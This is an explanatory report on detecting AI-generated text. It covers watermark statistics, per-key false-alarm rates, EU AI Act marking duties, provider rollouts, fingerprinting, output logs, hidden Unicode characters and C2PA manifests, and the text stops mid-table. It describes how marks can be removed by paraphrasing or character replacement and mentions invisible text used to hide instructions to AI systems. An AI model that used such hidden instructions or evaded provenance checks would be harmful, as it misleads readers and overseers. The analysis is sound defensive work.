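A watermark's signal grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the random noise grows only with the square root of the length, so the mark is easier to detect in longer texts. Rijo reports that in OpenAI's own tests of textGrain on unedited text, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens.

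If every passage had the same signal per token, a detector that finds 80% at 200 tokens should find about 98% at 400. The actual rate is lower, which suggests that passages on the same subject differ a good deal in signal, and that some leave the model so little choice of words that extra length improves detection only slowly. Detection was much weaker for mathematics, but OpenAI's text gives no percentage. Language may matter too. Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, told the journalist 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, that settings tuned on English cannot simply carry over to Chinese, because the two languages differ in vocabulary and statistics.

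Many chatbot replies are shorter than 200 tokens. Sander and colleagues detected 63% of marked answers at a false positive rate of 0.1% in their multilingual experiment, where those answers averaged 150 tokens.

TextSeal's entropy weighting recovers some of the lost signal. The detector multiplies each token's score by

w = 0.1 + 0.9 · (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)

where H is the token's entropy and H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest values in the text. Without the weights, the median p-value in one set of tests was about 1 in 60,000. Estimating the entropy with the original 27-billion-parameter model lowered it to about 1 in 160 million, but took 50 gigabytes of graphics memory. A compressed model with 0.8 billion parameters needed 1.4 gigabytes and reached about 1 in 1.6 million.

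### Finding marked stretches in a mixed document

Scoring a whole document dilutes the signal when only a few of its paragraphs were generated. Suppose a marked passage of 400 tokens scores 150 points more than unmarked text would. Scored alone, the passage is 7.5 standard deviations above the unmarked average, since the standard deviation for 400 tokens is 20. In a document of 4,000 tokens, the excess is still 150 points but the standard deviation is 63, so the score barely exceeds the cut-off for a 1% false-alarm rate. At 12,000 tokens, the excess is only 1.4 standard deviations and the test misses the passage.

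TextSeal's detector also tests parts of the document. It scores overlapping stretches of 50 tokens, 100 tokens, 200 tokens and so on, each starting half a length after the one before. A document of 12,000 tokens has about 960 of these stretches, and one of them may well score high by chance. The detector allows for this by multiplying the best stretch's p-value by the number of stretches. It also tests the whole document and combinations of up to five separate stretches, then takes the best of the three results and multiplies it by three. A stretch with a p-value of one in 100 million would end up at

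10⁻⁸ × 960 × 3 ≈ 0.00003

which is still strong evidence.

Sander and colleagues tested this by inserting 400-token marked answers into Wikipedia text. Scoring the whole document failed to reach a p-value of 0.01 once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. The search still gave p-values below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, where only 3.3% of the text was marked. In documents of 8,000 tokens, the search found the 400 marked tokens when they were in one, two or three pieces, but its performance broke down when they were split into five pieces of 80 tokens each. The penalty grows with the number of pieces because there are far more ways to choose five stretches of text than one.

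After flagging a document, the detector drops these penalties and uses a moving average of the scores to highlight individual sentences. A highlighted sentence is therefore weaker evidence than the flag on the document, and a teacher or editor should not treat it as a separate finding.

### Averaged over keys, or for the key in use?

Sander and colleagues also scored a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and the false positive rate never exceeded the rate they had set. But the p-values above, like distortion-freeness, hold on average over keys, while a provider tests millions of texts with a single key. Dao and colleagues examined this problem in November 2026, and checks like the Wikipedia test may miss it.

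Dao and colleagues use an imaginary watermark to show how the false positive rate for one key can differ from the average over all keys. If 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average rate is the promised 1%. But a provider that draws one of the bad keys has a rate of 10% for as long as it uses that key.

To see how much real keys differ, they drew 1,000 random keys for each scheme and tested them on 12 collections of text, including web pages, Python code, patents, court opinions and emails. They usually used the first 1,000 tokens of each of 10,000 documents. They set the cut-off for a false positive rate of 1% and called a key bad if its measured rate exceeded 1.5%. With 10,000 documents, fewer than one good key in a thousand would exceed 1.5% by chance.

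The false-alarm rate averaged over keys was about 1% or lower for every scheme on every collection, but the rates for individual keys varied much more.

| Scheme | Window | Bad keys, web pages | Bad keys, Python code | Bad keys, worst collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 1 token | 9.6% | 7.5% | 14.7% |
| Gumbel-max | 1 token | 10.4% | 11.0% | 14.7% |
| TextSeal | 1 token | 9.1% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
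| SynthID-Text, average score | 4 tokens | 0.0% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| textGrain | 4 tokens | 0.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

The false-alarm rate depends on the key because human texts share phrases. With a window of one token, the word "the" determines the green list for whatever token follows it, and those tokens make up a noticeable share of all English text. If the key puts many common nouns on that list, nearly every English document gets a few extra green tokens. If the key puts those nouns on the red list instead, the detector flags too few documents.

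Longer windows mostly remove the effect, because any particular run of four tokens is rare. When Dao and colleagues gave simplified green-list and Gumbel-max detectors a four-token window, the bad keys disappeared on web pages and Wikipedia. A few remained on code, where many files begin with the same licence text. Dao and colleagues' figures for TextSeal are probably too pessimistic for the version Sander and colleagues tested, which used a three-token window. However, longer windows make a mark easier to remove by editing.

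The problem occurs even without rough approximations. GaussMark, a scheme that hides its mark in the model's weights, has a p-value that is exactly right for every text when averaged over keys, but 17.1% of its keys were bad on a collection of chat logs.

*DenMark* (2026) is a counter-example. It describes a watermark for diffusion language models, which need not generate tokens from left to right. The highest false-alarm rate for any of 100 keys on either of two models was 0.98%, below the 1% target. This is partly because the detector is cautious, with an average rate of just over 0.6%.

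### When the text changes

A provider could avoid relying on the average by testing its own key. It would score a large sample of unmarked texts with that key and place the cut-off so that only 1% of them exceed it. If n sample texts have the p-values p₁ to pₙ, a new text with p-value p receives the corrected value

p̂ = (1 + number of sample texts with pᵢ ≤ p) / (n + 1)

This method, called calibration, works for the provider's actual key as long as future texts resemble the sample. Dao and colleagues calibrated every key on 10,000 web pages. Hardly any bad keys were left when they tested other pages from the same source, but on Python code, calibration raised the share of bad green-list keys from 7.5% to 23.8%. It had corrected each key for phrases common on web pages, and those corrections were wrong for code.

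Calibration mattered most for SynthID-Text, which has two detectors. One averages the 0s and 1s of the chosen tokens and compares the result with the average expected by chance. The Bayesian detector uses a model trained on marked and unmarked examples to estimate the probability that a text carries the mark. No formula gives the Bayesian detector's scores for unmarked text, so calibration is the only way to set its cut-off. The table shows both detectors' false positive rates, averaged over 1,000 keys, after calibration on web pages with a target of 1%.

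| Kind of text | Average score | Bayesian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from the same source | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Wikipedia | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Scientific papers | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Chat logs | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| Business emails | 1.0% | 10.7% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 1.0% | 20.4% |
| Court opinions | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Python code | 1.0% | 34.1% |

All 1,000 keys produced too many false alarms on Python code, so choosing a different key would not have helped. The simpler detector's false-alarm rate stayed at about 1% on the same files, so the problem is the trained detector, not the watermark. Sander and colleagues had already left the Bayesian detector out of their comparisons, saying that its false positive rate is uncontrolled and its estimates depend on the training texts.

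Text also changes over time. Dao and colleagues calibrated detectors on web pages from one year and tested them on pages from later years between 2013 and 2025. The Bayesian detector deteriorated fastest, while the average-score detector and textGrain hardly changed.

Even with the right kind of text, the false positive rate depends on which examples the provider happens to collect. In simulations, *Watermarking* (2026) calibrated a detector 60 times, each time on a different sample of 500 marked and 500 unmarked examples. The false positive rate varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points around a target of 1%, so a rate of 1.5% would be unremarkable. The detector abstains if the evidence supports neither attributing a text to a provider nor ruling the provider out. Its error limit is set at 1% for wrongly attributing a text and 10% for wrongly ruling the provider out.

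### How much applies to the detectors in use?

Dao and colleagues had no access to any company's detector or key. OpenAI has not published its textGrain detector, so they rebuilt one from the technical report. For SynthID-Text they could use released code. They inferred that the Bayesian detector is in service because Google DeepMind's paper emphasizes it, but they say they cannot confirm this. They trained the Bayesian detector once, on text from a model of only 270 million parameters, and used it for all keys. Google or Anthropic may instead use the average score, calibrate separately for code, or have trained on much more varied text.

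Their abstract nevertheless names SynthID and textGrain as failing to provide the intended control. The evidence supports a milder conclusion for textGrain, since a randomly chosen key had less than a one-in-twenty chance of being bad even on the worst collection, and OpenAI could rule this out by testing its key on the kinds of text it expects. For SynthID-Text, the risk depends almost entirely on which detector a company runs. An error rate of 34% on code would be disqualifying, and outsiders currently can't tell whether a company's detector has that error rate.

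### A stricter cut-off

Dao and colleagues recommend a cut-off that guards against keys with high false positive rates and can be set without sample texts. If the detector flags only p-values up to t, the false positive rate averaged over keys is at most t. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be much larger than its average, so the share of keys whose own rate exceeds b is at most t/b.

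If the target is a, the provider sets b to a/2 and also wants at most a share a/2 of keys to exceed it. This requires

t = (a/2) · (a/2) = a²/4

For a target of 1%, the cut-off is a p-value of 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. The chance of either drawing a bad key or getting a false alarm from a good one is then at most 1%. Among the schemes with a usable p-value, no tested key was bad at this cut-off on any collection. The green-list passage from the start would need 77 green tokens instead of 66. It has 80, so it would still be flagged.

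The drawback is a lower detection rate, though the drop was small for most schemes on marked texts of 1,000 tokens. Detection stayed at 99.9% for textGrain and fell from 98.6% to 95.3% for Gumbel-max and from 97.8% to 93.4% for SynthID-Text's average score. GaussMark had the largest drop, from 99.4% to 89.4%. Different models generated the texts, so these figures are better for measuring the loss within each scheme than for ranking the schemes.

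A stricter cut-off reduces detection far more for short texts. OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate if we assume that scores follow a normal curve with the same spread for marked and unmarked text. A detector that finds 80% of marked 200-token passages at a 1% false-alarm rate would find about a fifth of them at 0.0025%. For 400-token passages, the detection rate would drop from 95% to just under half.

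Calibration can't fix the Bayesian detector. With n sample texts, the smallest p-value it can give is 1/(n + 1), so the provider would need about 40,000 samples for each key, and the result would still hold only for text of the same kind. Dao and colleagues advise against calibrated detectors wherever a false accusation would do serious harm.

### What a flag means when few texts are marked

Suppose a university tests 10,000 texts, of which 5% carry the mark, with a detector that finds 80% of marked texts. It flags 400 of the 500 marked texts. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 95 of the 9,500 unmarked ones, so about 81% of the texts it flags are marked.

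If the false positive rate is really 10%, about what Dao and colleagues measured for the Bayesian detector on business emails, there are 950 false flags and only 30% of all flags are right. At 34%, the rate they measured on Python code, there would be about 3,200 false flags and 11% of all flags would be right. In both cases, the university would see the same report, with a stated false positive rate of 1%.

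By the rough estimate above, the stricter cut-off would find only about 95 of the 500 marked texts when each is 200 tokens long, but it would flag fewer than one unmarked text on average. A university considering disciplinary action might well prefer this cut-off. A researcher estimating how much marked text is in circulation would prefer the looser one, and could subtract the expected false flags from the total if the false positive rate is known.

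Repeating the test on a disputed text doesn't help, because the same text, key and detector settings give the same score. The university would need separate evidence, such as earlier drafts. Li told 樊 that a detected watermark can only be a lead for checking where a text came from.

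## Which models' text is marked today, and who can check it?

A university can test an essay for a watermark only if the company behind the model marked the text and lets the university use its detector. This is the position of the three largest providers in early December 2026.

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | SynthID-Text | a version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Marked text | most of what its models write | all current Claude models, worldwide | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU (being rolled out); elsewhere only for API customers who switch it on |
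| Since | 2024 or earlier | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Who can use the text detector | journalists, researchers and media professionals, from a waitlist | approved organisations | approved researchers and expert organisations |

### How far the three companies have got

Google has marked text for the longest, but its exact coverage is unclear. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, wrote in August that Google marks most of the text its models generate. Google signed the EU's Code of Practice in July, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) mentions SynthID but does not list the products or regions in which text carries it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has also released its software for marking text, so other developers can mark their own models' output. They cannot use the software to test for Google's mark, because that requires Google's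 key. Google opened a waitlist for its detector in May 2025, and according to the newsletter writer mvidmar, the tool was still in early access a year later.

Anthropic promised in August that new Claude models would mark their text from launch and that older ones would follow, and it has largely kept that promise. On December 3, its help page listed 19 models, all with a text watermark in the company's own products. All but the old Claude Opus 3 also have the watermark when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A version of the page from before November 10 still showed gaps in coverage for four older models.

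Anthropic says it applies the mark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users cannot turn it off. On six of the older models, though, the mark may be unreliable if developers change the temperature or two related sampling settings.

Anthropic's detection API, announced in August, is now in private preview. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some companies that need to check their own Claude output. Everyone else can check only files, using a free tool that reads the signed metadata in them.

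OpenAI's progress is less clear. On October 5 it said that within weeks it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex for "eligible" EU users on all plans. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say what makes output eligible. From that day, API customers in any country could turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. On November 6 the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) still described the ChatGPT watermark as "EU-first, rolling out", and OpenAI does not appear to have announced since then that the rollout is complete.

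OpenAI could have done this much earlier. Willison (2024), discussing a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that the company had had working prototypes for a couple of years. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it used watermarks and a rival didn't. EU law reduces that commercial risk because rivals selling in the EU now have the same duty.

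### Other companies and open-weight models

The European Commission's list of November 18 names 103 signatories to the part of the Code for providers, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Signing commits a company to mark text but does not show that it already uses a watermark. Meta has published TextSeal, but InfoQ describes the company's marking only for images, audio and video. Microsoft and Mistral do not appear to have said which scheme they use for text, although Claude's output carries Anthropic's mark when served through Microsoft's cloud.

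xAI, Amazon and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. They still have to obey the law if they offer their systems in the EU. The European Commission says that companies outside the Code must show that their own measures are adequate, and that the authorities in different countries will assess this individually.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the largest gap in marking. People who run a model on their own computer control the software that draws its tokens, so they can leave out the watermark. A mark in the model's weights, such as GaussMark, would at least come with the download, but the final Code softened the first draft's requirements for marking at the model level. A business that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model and offers it in the EU must by law mark the output, but little stops someone at home from using the same model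 to write unmarked text.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that came onto the EU market on or after that date. Older systems, such as ChatGPT, had until December 2 to comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that a later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, added the extra four months.

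The EU AI Act's marking requirement has two exemptions, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report from the day of the deadline. One is for systems that only help with editing and do not substantially change the user's input. The other is for systems that the law authorises to detect or prevent crime. A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement is only beginning. 凤凰网 reports that Poland's AI office, which opened on October 28, was the first national enforcement body of its kind in the EU to be fully set up.

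The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on June 10, specifies marking techniques that the law leaves open. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can rely on the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance. The Code generally calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all the legal requirements. Free-form text, such as a chat reply, needs only the watermark, but if the user exports it to a file format that can hold metadata, the provider has to add metadata too. Text under 200 tokens needs no watermark. Content fingerprints and logs are optional, although the first draft required them "where necessary".

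Article 50(2) requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. In the European Commission (2026) study of text marking, effectiveness means the ability to tell AI text from human text, and robustness means resilience to editing. Reliability means working consistently across kinds of text and being hard to forge, and interoperability means that one approach to detection can serve all providers. According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code instead considers a solution effective if people can access and understand the results, and it sets no specific numerical measure.

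Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories may rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities can review. For text, the duty begins at about 200 tokens. At that length, OpenAI's detector missed one in five psychology passages even before any editing, and nobody has yet established whether that is good enough.

Rules elsewhere put less pressure on companies to watermark text. California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text. China's labelling rules of September 2025 cover text. They require visible notices and tags in file metadata but only encourage watermarks.

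### Why the public cannot run the test

The Code requires providers to offer a detector, in principle free of charge. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if the detector is costly to run. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations always get free access without limits on volume.

For free-form text, however, the Code lets providers restrict the detector to verified experts, to compensate for the watermark's lower reliability. OpenAI similarly cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. The restriction is sensible because people might often misread a result, but it works against the Code's stated aim of helping the public identify AI-generated content, since someone who receives a suspicious letter has to find an approved organisation willing to test it.

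Even an approved organisation has to ask each company separately. Anthropic uses a version of Google's method but its own key, so Google's detector will not recognise text from Claude. The Code gives providers until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. They could use a standard interface that passes a query to the right detector, put a publicly readable signpost in the content, run a shared detection service, or use another method that works equally well.

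Running more detectors on a text raises the chance of a false positive. If three independent detectors each have a false positive rate of 1%, an unmarked text has about a 3% chance of setting off at least one of them. With twenty detectors, the chance is about 18%. To offset this, a shared service would need a stricter cut-off for each key, which would make it miss more marked text.

### What a positive result does not show

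Claude's translations carry its watermark, so an announcement that a person wrote in German can test positive once Claude translates it into English. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised this problem for press releases that people draft and Claude only translates, formats or cleans up. Light proofreading is less of a concern.

A watermark also does not mean the company must label the announcement as AI-generated. Article 50(4) separately requires a label on certain text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Barnes & Thornburg add that the EU's list of public-interest topics does not automatically include ordinary marketing.

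Anthropic says that its watermark shows nothing about who owns or wrote a text and does not change users' rights under its terms. Someone may also have cut the marked text or combined it with other writing after Claude produced it. 樊 reports that OpenAI gives similar warnings and says that the mark cannot show how much of a passage came from a human and how much from AI.

A watermark score can't show how much of a document an AI wrote, because it depends on both how many tokens the model chose and how much choice it had. Under the Gumbel-max rule, 100 marked tokens with an entropy of 0.8 each (in natural logarithms) raise the expected score by at least 52 points, as do 400 marked tokens with an entropy of 0.2 each. The same score on a 400-token document could therefore mean that the model wrote a quarter of it or all of it.

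### Is marking worth it?

The Code's drafters argue that people increasingly struggle to tell AI text from human writing, which makes fraud, impersonation and large-scale misinformation easier. Watermarks can help most when nobody is trying to hide where the text came from, for example when a researcher measures how much of a website a particular model wrote. They help much less against a determined fraudster, who can switch to an unmarked model. Goedecke objects that the marks are also trivial to remove.

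Some users complained in August that watermarks would make Claude write worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts rejected this, and the tests on Gemini and TextSeal largely support them. The lack of choice is a more reasonable complaint. Claude's text is marked even for customers in countries that don't require it, and Barnes & Thornburg note that Anthropic disclosed the change in a help-page update. Google supports transparency, but Massin warns that too many overlapping labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to understand what they are looking at.

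False accusations are probably the most serious worry. In OpenAI's 2023 survey, 69% of ChatGPT users expected cheating-detection technology to lead to false accusations. Restricting access to detectors means fewer people can make careless accusations, but it also puts the accused at a disadvantage. A university can apply to use Anthropic's detector, but a student whose essay it flags has no direct way to repeat the test or try it on their other work.

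## How can text be recognised without changing its words?

A publisher can use content fingerprints to recognise its own articles without a key or a hidden signal. Some fingerprints tolerate much more editing than others, but these also match more unrelated texts.

### Exact hashes

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 256-bit code, and changing even one comma produces a completely different code. Different texts practically never share a code by accident, so a match means that two texts are identical. A match does not prove copying, because two people can independently write "Thank you for your email."

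Texts that look identical can still have different hashes. Some programs end each line with two characters where others use one, and "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. *A Conformant Mechanism for Content Binding in Text Streams* (Condrey, 2026), a proposal for attaching signatures to plain text, notes that some systems silently convert between the two forms when they store or copy text. Software can avoid the problem by converting every text to a standard form before hashing it. If it also ignores capitalisation, punctuation and extra spaces, the hash stays the same after reformatting, but changing a single word still produces a different hash.

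### Overlapping word sequences

To tolerate small edits, software can hash short overlapping pieces of a text. Words 1 to 5 form the first piece, words 2 to 6 the second, and so on, so a passage of 100 words has 96 five-word sequences. If A and B are the sets of sequences in two texts, the Jaccard measure is the number they share divided by the number that occur in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

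If someone changes every tenth word of the passage, starting with the fifth, each changed word alters five sequences. The ten changes therefore replace 50 sequences with 50 new ones and leave 46 intact. J falls from 1 to 46/146, or about 0.32, although 90% of the words are the same.

The position of the edits matters as much as their number. Changing ten words in a row would destroy only 14 sequences and leave J at about 0.75. Changing every fifth word would destroy all 96 and reduce J to 0, even though the two texts would still share 80 words out of 100.

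Comparing full sets is too slow for millions of documents. MinHash, which Andrei Broder devised in 1997 for the AltaVista search engine, replaces each set with a short list of numbers. The software applies a hash function to every sequence in a text and keeps only the smallest result. Of all the sequences that occur in either text, each is equally likely to have the smallest value. The two texts' smallest values agree exactly when that sequence occurs in both, so

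P(smallest values agree) = J

With 128 hash functions, the share of agreeing values estimates J. For the edited passage, the standard error is √(0.32 × 0.68 / 128), or about 0.04. At four bytes per value, the fingerprint is 512 bytes, however long the text is.

Even comparing these short lists pair by pair takes too long in a large collection. A common shortcut divides the 128 values into 32 groups of four and examines only those documents that agree on a whole group. The chance of finding a match this way is

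1 − (1 − J⁴)³²

This is almost 100% for the passage with ten changed words in a row but only 27% for the one with scattered changes. Smaller groups would detect more edited copies but would also lead to more comparisons between unrelated texts.

Jaccard is a poor measure for excerpts. If a chatbot reproduces the original 100 words inside an answer of 2,000 words, J is only about 0.05. Winnowing, which Saul Schleimer, Daniel Wilkerson and Alex Aiken published in 2003 and which the plagiarism checker MOSS uses, handles this case better. The software hashes every sequence of k words, looks at each run of w neighbouring hashes and keeps the smallest one in the run, along with its position. Two texts that share a whole run keep the same hash from it. The software is therefore certain to find any shared stretch of at least

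w + k − 1 words

With k = 5 and w = 16, it finds every copied stretch of 20 words while storing only about 12% of the hashes. It could miss the passage with scattered changes, because the longest unchanged stretches in that passage are nine words. Setting w to 5 would guarantee a match for that passage too, but would require storing about a third of the hashes.

Both methods detect shared wording, whatever the reason for it. Two newspapers that quote the same speech will match, as will contracts with the same standard clauses. Plagiarism checkers can filter out stock phrases by ignoring sequences that occur in many documents. A publisher that finds a long match still has to rule out a common source, such as a news agency's report.

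### Comparing meaning

A paraphrase may have no five-word sequence in common with the original. To recognise it, software can use embedding vectors, the lists of numbers with which retrieval systems search for passages. The usual measure of similarity between vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two texts' vectors is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested a vector model on English translations of foreign novels. Random pairs of paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09, while different translations of the same paragraph averaged 0.76.

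The translations also show why a high score is weak evidence of copying. Two translators working separately from the same French page can produce texts that score highly, and so might two reporters summarising the same court ruling. The method can also fail to separate texts with opposite meanings, because adding "not" to a long paragraph may barely change its vector.

### Searching a provider's log

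Krishna and colleagues proposed recognising a model's output by searching the provider's log for a sufficiently similar text. The method does not change the output, so it works as well for code and mathematics as for prose, provided the answers are long and varied enough to tell apart.

To test it, they built an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model and used it to rewrite answers to open-ended questions. At its strongest setting, the model changed roughly 60% of the wording and reordered the content. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for answers from one small model, GPT2-XL.

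| Detector | Original answers | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 56% |
| Log, compared by vectors | 100% | 88% |
| Log, compared by shared words | 100% | 98% |

Simple word matching beat the vectors, probably because names and technical terms are hard to replace. The gap widened when the log also contained two other models' answers to the same questions. Vector detection fell to 75%, while word matching still detected 95%. Many stored answers now had nearly the same meaning, and the vectors were worse than word matching at telling them apart.

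Those logs held only 3,000 to 9,000 answers. In a larger test on text in the style of Wikipedia, detection of paraphrases fell from 90% to 80% as the log grew from 1 million to 15 million entries. For text in the style of books, it fell only from 98% to 97%. In a log of 2 million entries, word matching detected under 25% of paraphrases when queries were 20 tokens long, but the rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens, a quarter of the length at which the EU's watermarking duty begins.

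Repeated paraphrasing reduces detection further. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which five rounds cut the log's detection accuracy by 75%. It leaves open whether the rewritten texts kept their meaning. Krishna and colleagues had avoided repeated rounds in their tests because they expected the meaning to drift too far. If it does, the result is in effect a different text, and the log's failure to recognise it is not really a defect.

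False matches are a more serious problem for a large provider. Krishna and colleagues expected a service with 5 million queries a day to log nearly 2 billion entries in a year. Suppose a similarity threshold falsely matches 1% of human texts when they are checked against a log of 15 million entries. If each entry had the same independent chance of causing a false match, that threshold would flag about 70% of human texts checked against the larger log. Real entries cluster around popular subjects, so the true figure should be lower. The provider would still have to raise the threshold, and would then miss more paraphrases. It could reduce false matches by searching only entries from the relevant dates, such as the two weeks students had to write an essay.

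A log can also perfectly match human writing that the model has repeated. If a model has reproduced the Gettysburg Address for someone, a search of the log will flag Lincoln's speech as AI-generated. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the model's training data to catch memorised passages. That would not help a student who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an essay. The corrected essay is logged almost unchanged, so the student's copy will later match the log, whereas light proofreading leaves little or no watermark.

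Storing a model's output is cheap. In 2023 Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's output would fill 5 terabytes a month, about the capacity of a portable hard disk, and that one search of it would take 130 seconds on a laptop. Traffic has grown since, but storage is still affordable for a provider with the money to run the model.

Privacy is harder to protect. Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal that someone's confidential letter passed through the chatbot, so Krishna and colleagues would let only trusted users, such as teachers, search the log, and would limit the number of searches. They also argue that detecting AI text may justify temporarily overriding a user's request for deletion under EU law, while Puccetti sees a conflict with the right to erasure. The EU code leaves logging optional, so providers have little reason to test this in court. If they delete conversations after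 30 days, nobody can use the log to identify an essay from last term.

A provider could reduce the privacy problem by storing fingerprints instead of full texts. Puccetti says this would avoid the problem, but anyone who can guess a text can compute its fingerprint and check for a match. MinHash and winnowing have worked on copied text for decades, so Puccetti is too pessimistic in writing that researchers do not study fingerprints for text because identifiable features are hard to extract. The claim is fair for text that someone has thoroughly reworded.

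### Hidden and look-alike characters

An owner can hide a mark between the words or in the punctuation instead of comparing texts. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no width and several kinds of space that look much the same. One invisible character can stand for 0 and another for 1. Or each space can be any of four similar-looking kinds, so that it carries two bits. The 99 spaces in a 100-word passage can then hold 24 bytes, which is enough to give every copy a different code.

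These marks do not depend on entropy, so they can be used in a statute or a list of dates, where changing a word would be unacceptable. They are less suitable for program code, where an unusual space can cause an error.

They are also easy to remove. Goedecke (2026) explains in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that a program only has to replace each look-alike with the ordinary character. He noticed odd spaces in text copied from ChatGPT and suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic have marked output this way, but he is unsure. His firmer example is Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which for a time varied the apostrophe in "Today's date" to tag suspicious requests from Chinese users. The mark was in the text the tool sent to the model, so it is not evidence of a watermark in Claude's answers.

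The best-known use of look-alike characters to catch copying was by the song lyrics website Genius. From 2016, it made the 2nd, 5th, 13th, 14th, 16th and 20th apostrophes in some of its lyrics curly and the others straight. If straight apostrophes are read as dots and curly ones as dashes, the first 22 spell "red handed" in Morse code. Coin tosses would produce the same sequence about once in 4 million attempts.

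In June 2019 Genius told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had found more than 100 of its lyrics in the boxes that Google shows above search results. Google had licensed lyrics from LyricFind, which replied that the same lyrics were on many other websites and that its staff might have taken them from one of those without knowing where they came from. The apostrophes were strong evidence that the text had once been on Genius, but they could not show who had copied it.

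Genius sued Google and LyricFind in December 2019. It did not own the copyright in the lyrics, so it relied mainly on its terms of service, which prohibited commercial copying. A federal judge dismissed the case in August 2020, ruling that this was in substance a copyright claim and that federal copyright law overrides such claims under state law. An appeals court agreed in March 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023. The apostrophes were persuasive evidence of copying, but no court had to decide whether they proved it.

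### Signed metadata in plain text

The main standard for signed metadata now has a way to attach it to a chat reply, although the EU code assumes this is impossible. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the standard, which is also called C2PA. Version 2.3 of the specification added support for signed statements of origin, called manifests, in plain text files. The version history dates this release to December 2025 (C2PA, 2026).

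The method uses Unicode's 256 variation selectors, invisible characters that normally indicate which form of the preceding character to display, such as a colour emoji instead of a black-and-white symbol. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each value can have its own selector. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes the scheme as a simple substitution of one selector for each byte. A manifest of 2,000 bytes therefore adds 2,000 invisible characters.

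Version 2.4 offers two other methods for more structured text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library, puts the invisible string at the end of plain text, a labelled block in a comment in program code, and a tag in the header of a web page. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another library, the specification reserves the invisible method for cases where no other is feasible.

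To check a text, the software removes the invisible string, converts accented letters to a standard form, hashes the result and compares this hash with the one in the manifest. This works if someone copies the whole text. The manifest is at the end, so a copy of only the first paragraph lacks it. A copy of only the last paragraph includes the manifest, but the hashes no longer match.

Unicode experts object to the scheme. Constable and Hadley say its characters are valid but it breaks the rules for using them. In March 2026, Freytag, Davis and Scherer proposed in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that software should display misplaced variation selectors as missing characters, typically small boxes, because attackers can use invisible text to hide instructions to an AI system. Under that rule, a C2PA manifest would appear as a long row of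 boxes, which people would presumably delete.

Condrey instead proposes a visible block with marked start and end lines, similar to the format encrypted emails have used for decades. Readers can see that something is attached, and software that recognises the block can show a small icon in its place. Condrey concedes that removing the block is trivial and leaves no trace. The signature also covers only the text before the first block, so an attacker can add a paragraph after the block that looks like part of the signed document.

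C2PA also allows a manifest to be stored in a repository separate from the text, and recommends this for formats that do not support embedding. A copied paragraph then needs some other link to its manifest, which a content fingerprint could provide.

### What survives copying, retyping and clean-up

Clean-up here means that software standardises spaces and punctuation and deletes invisible characters, as programs that load documents into retrieval systems may do.

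| Method | Copy and paste | Retyping or scanning | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | matches if the whole text arrives intact | fails after one error | matches if the owner cleaned the original in the same way |
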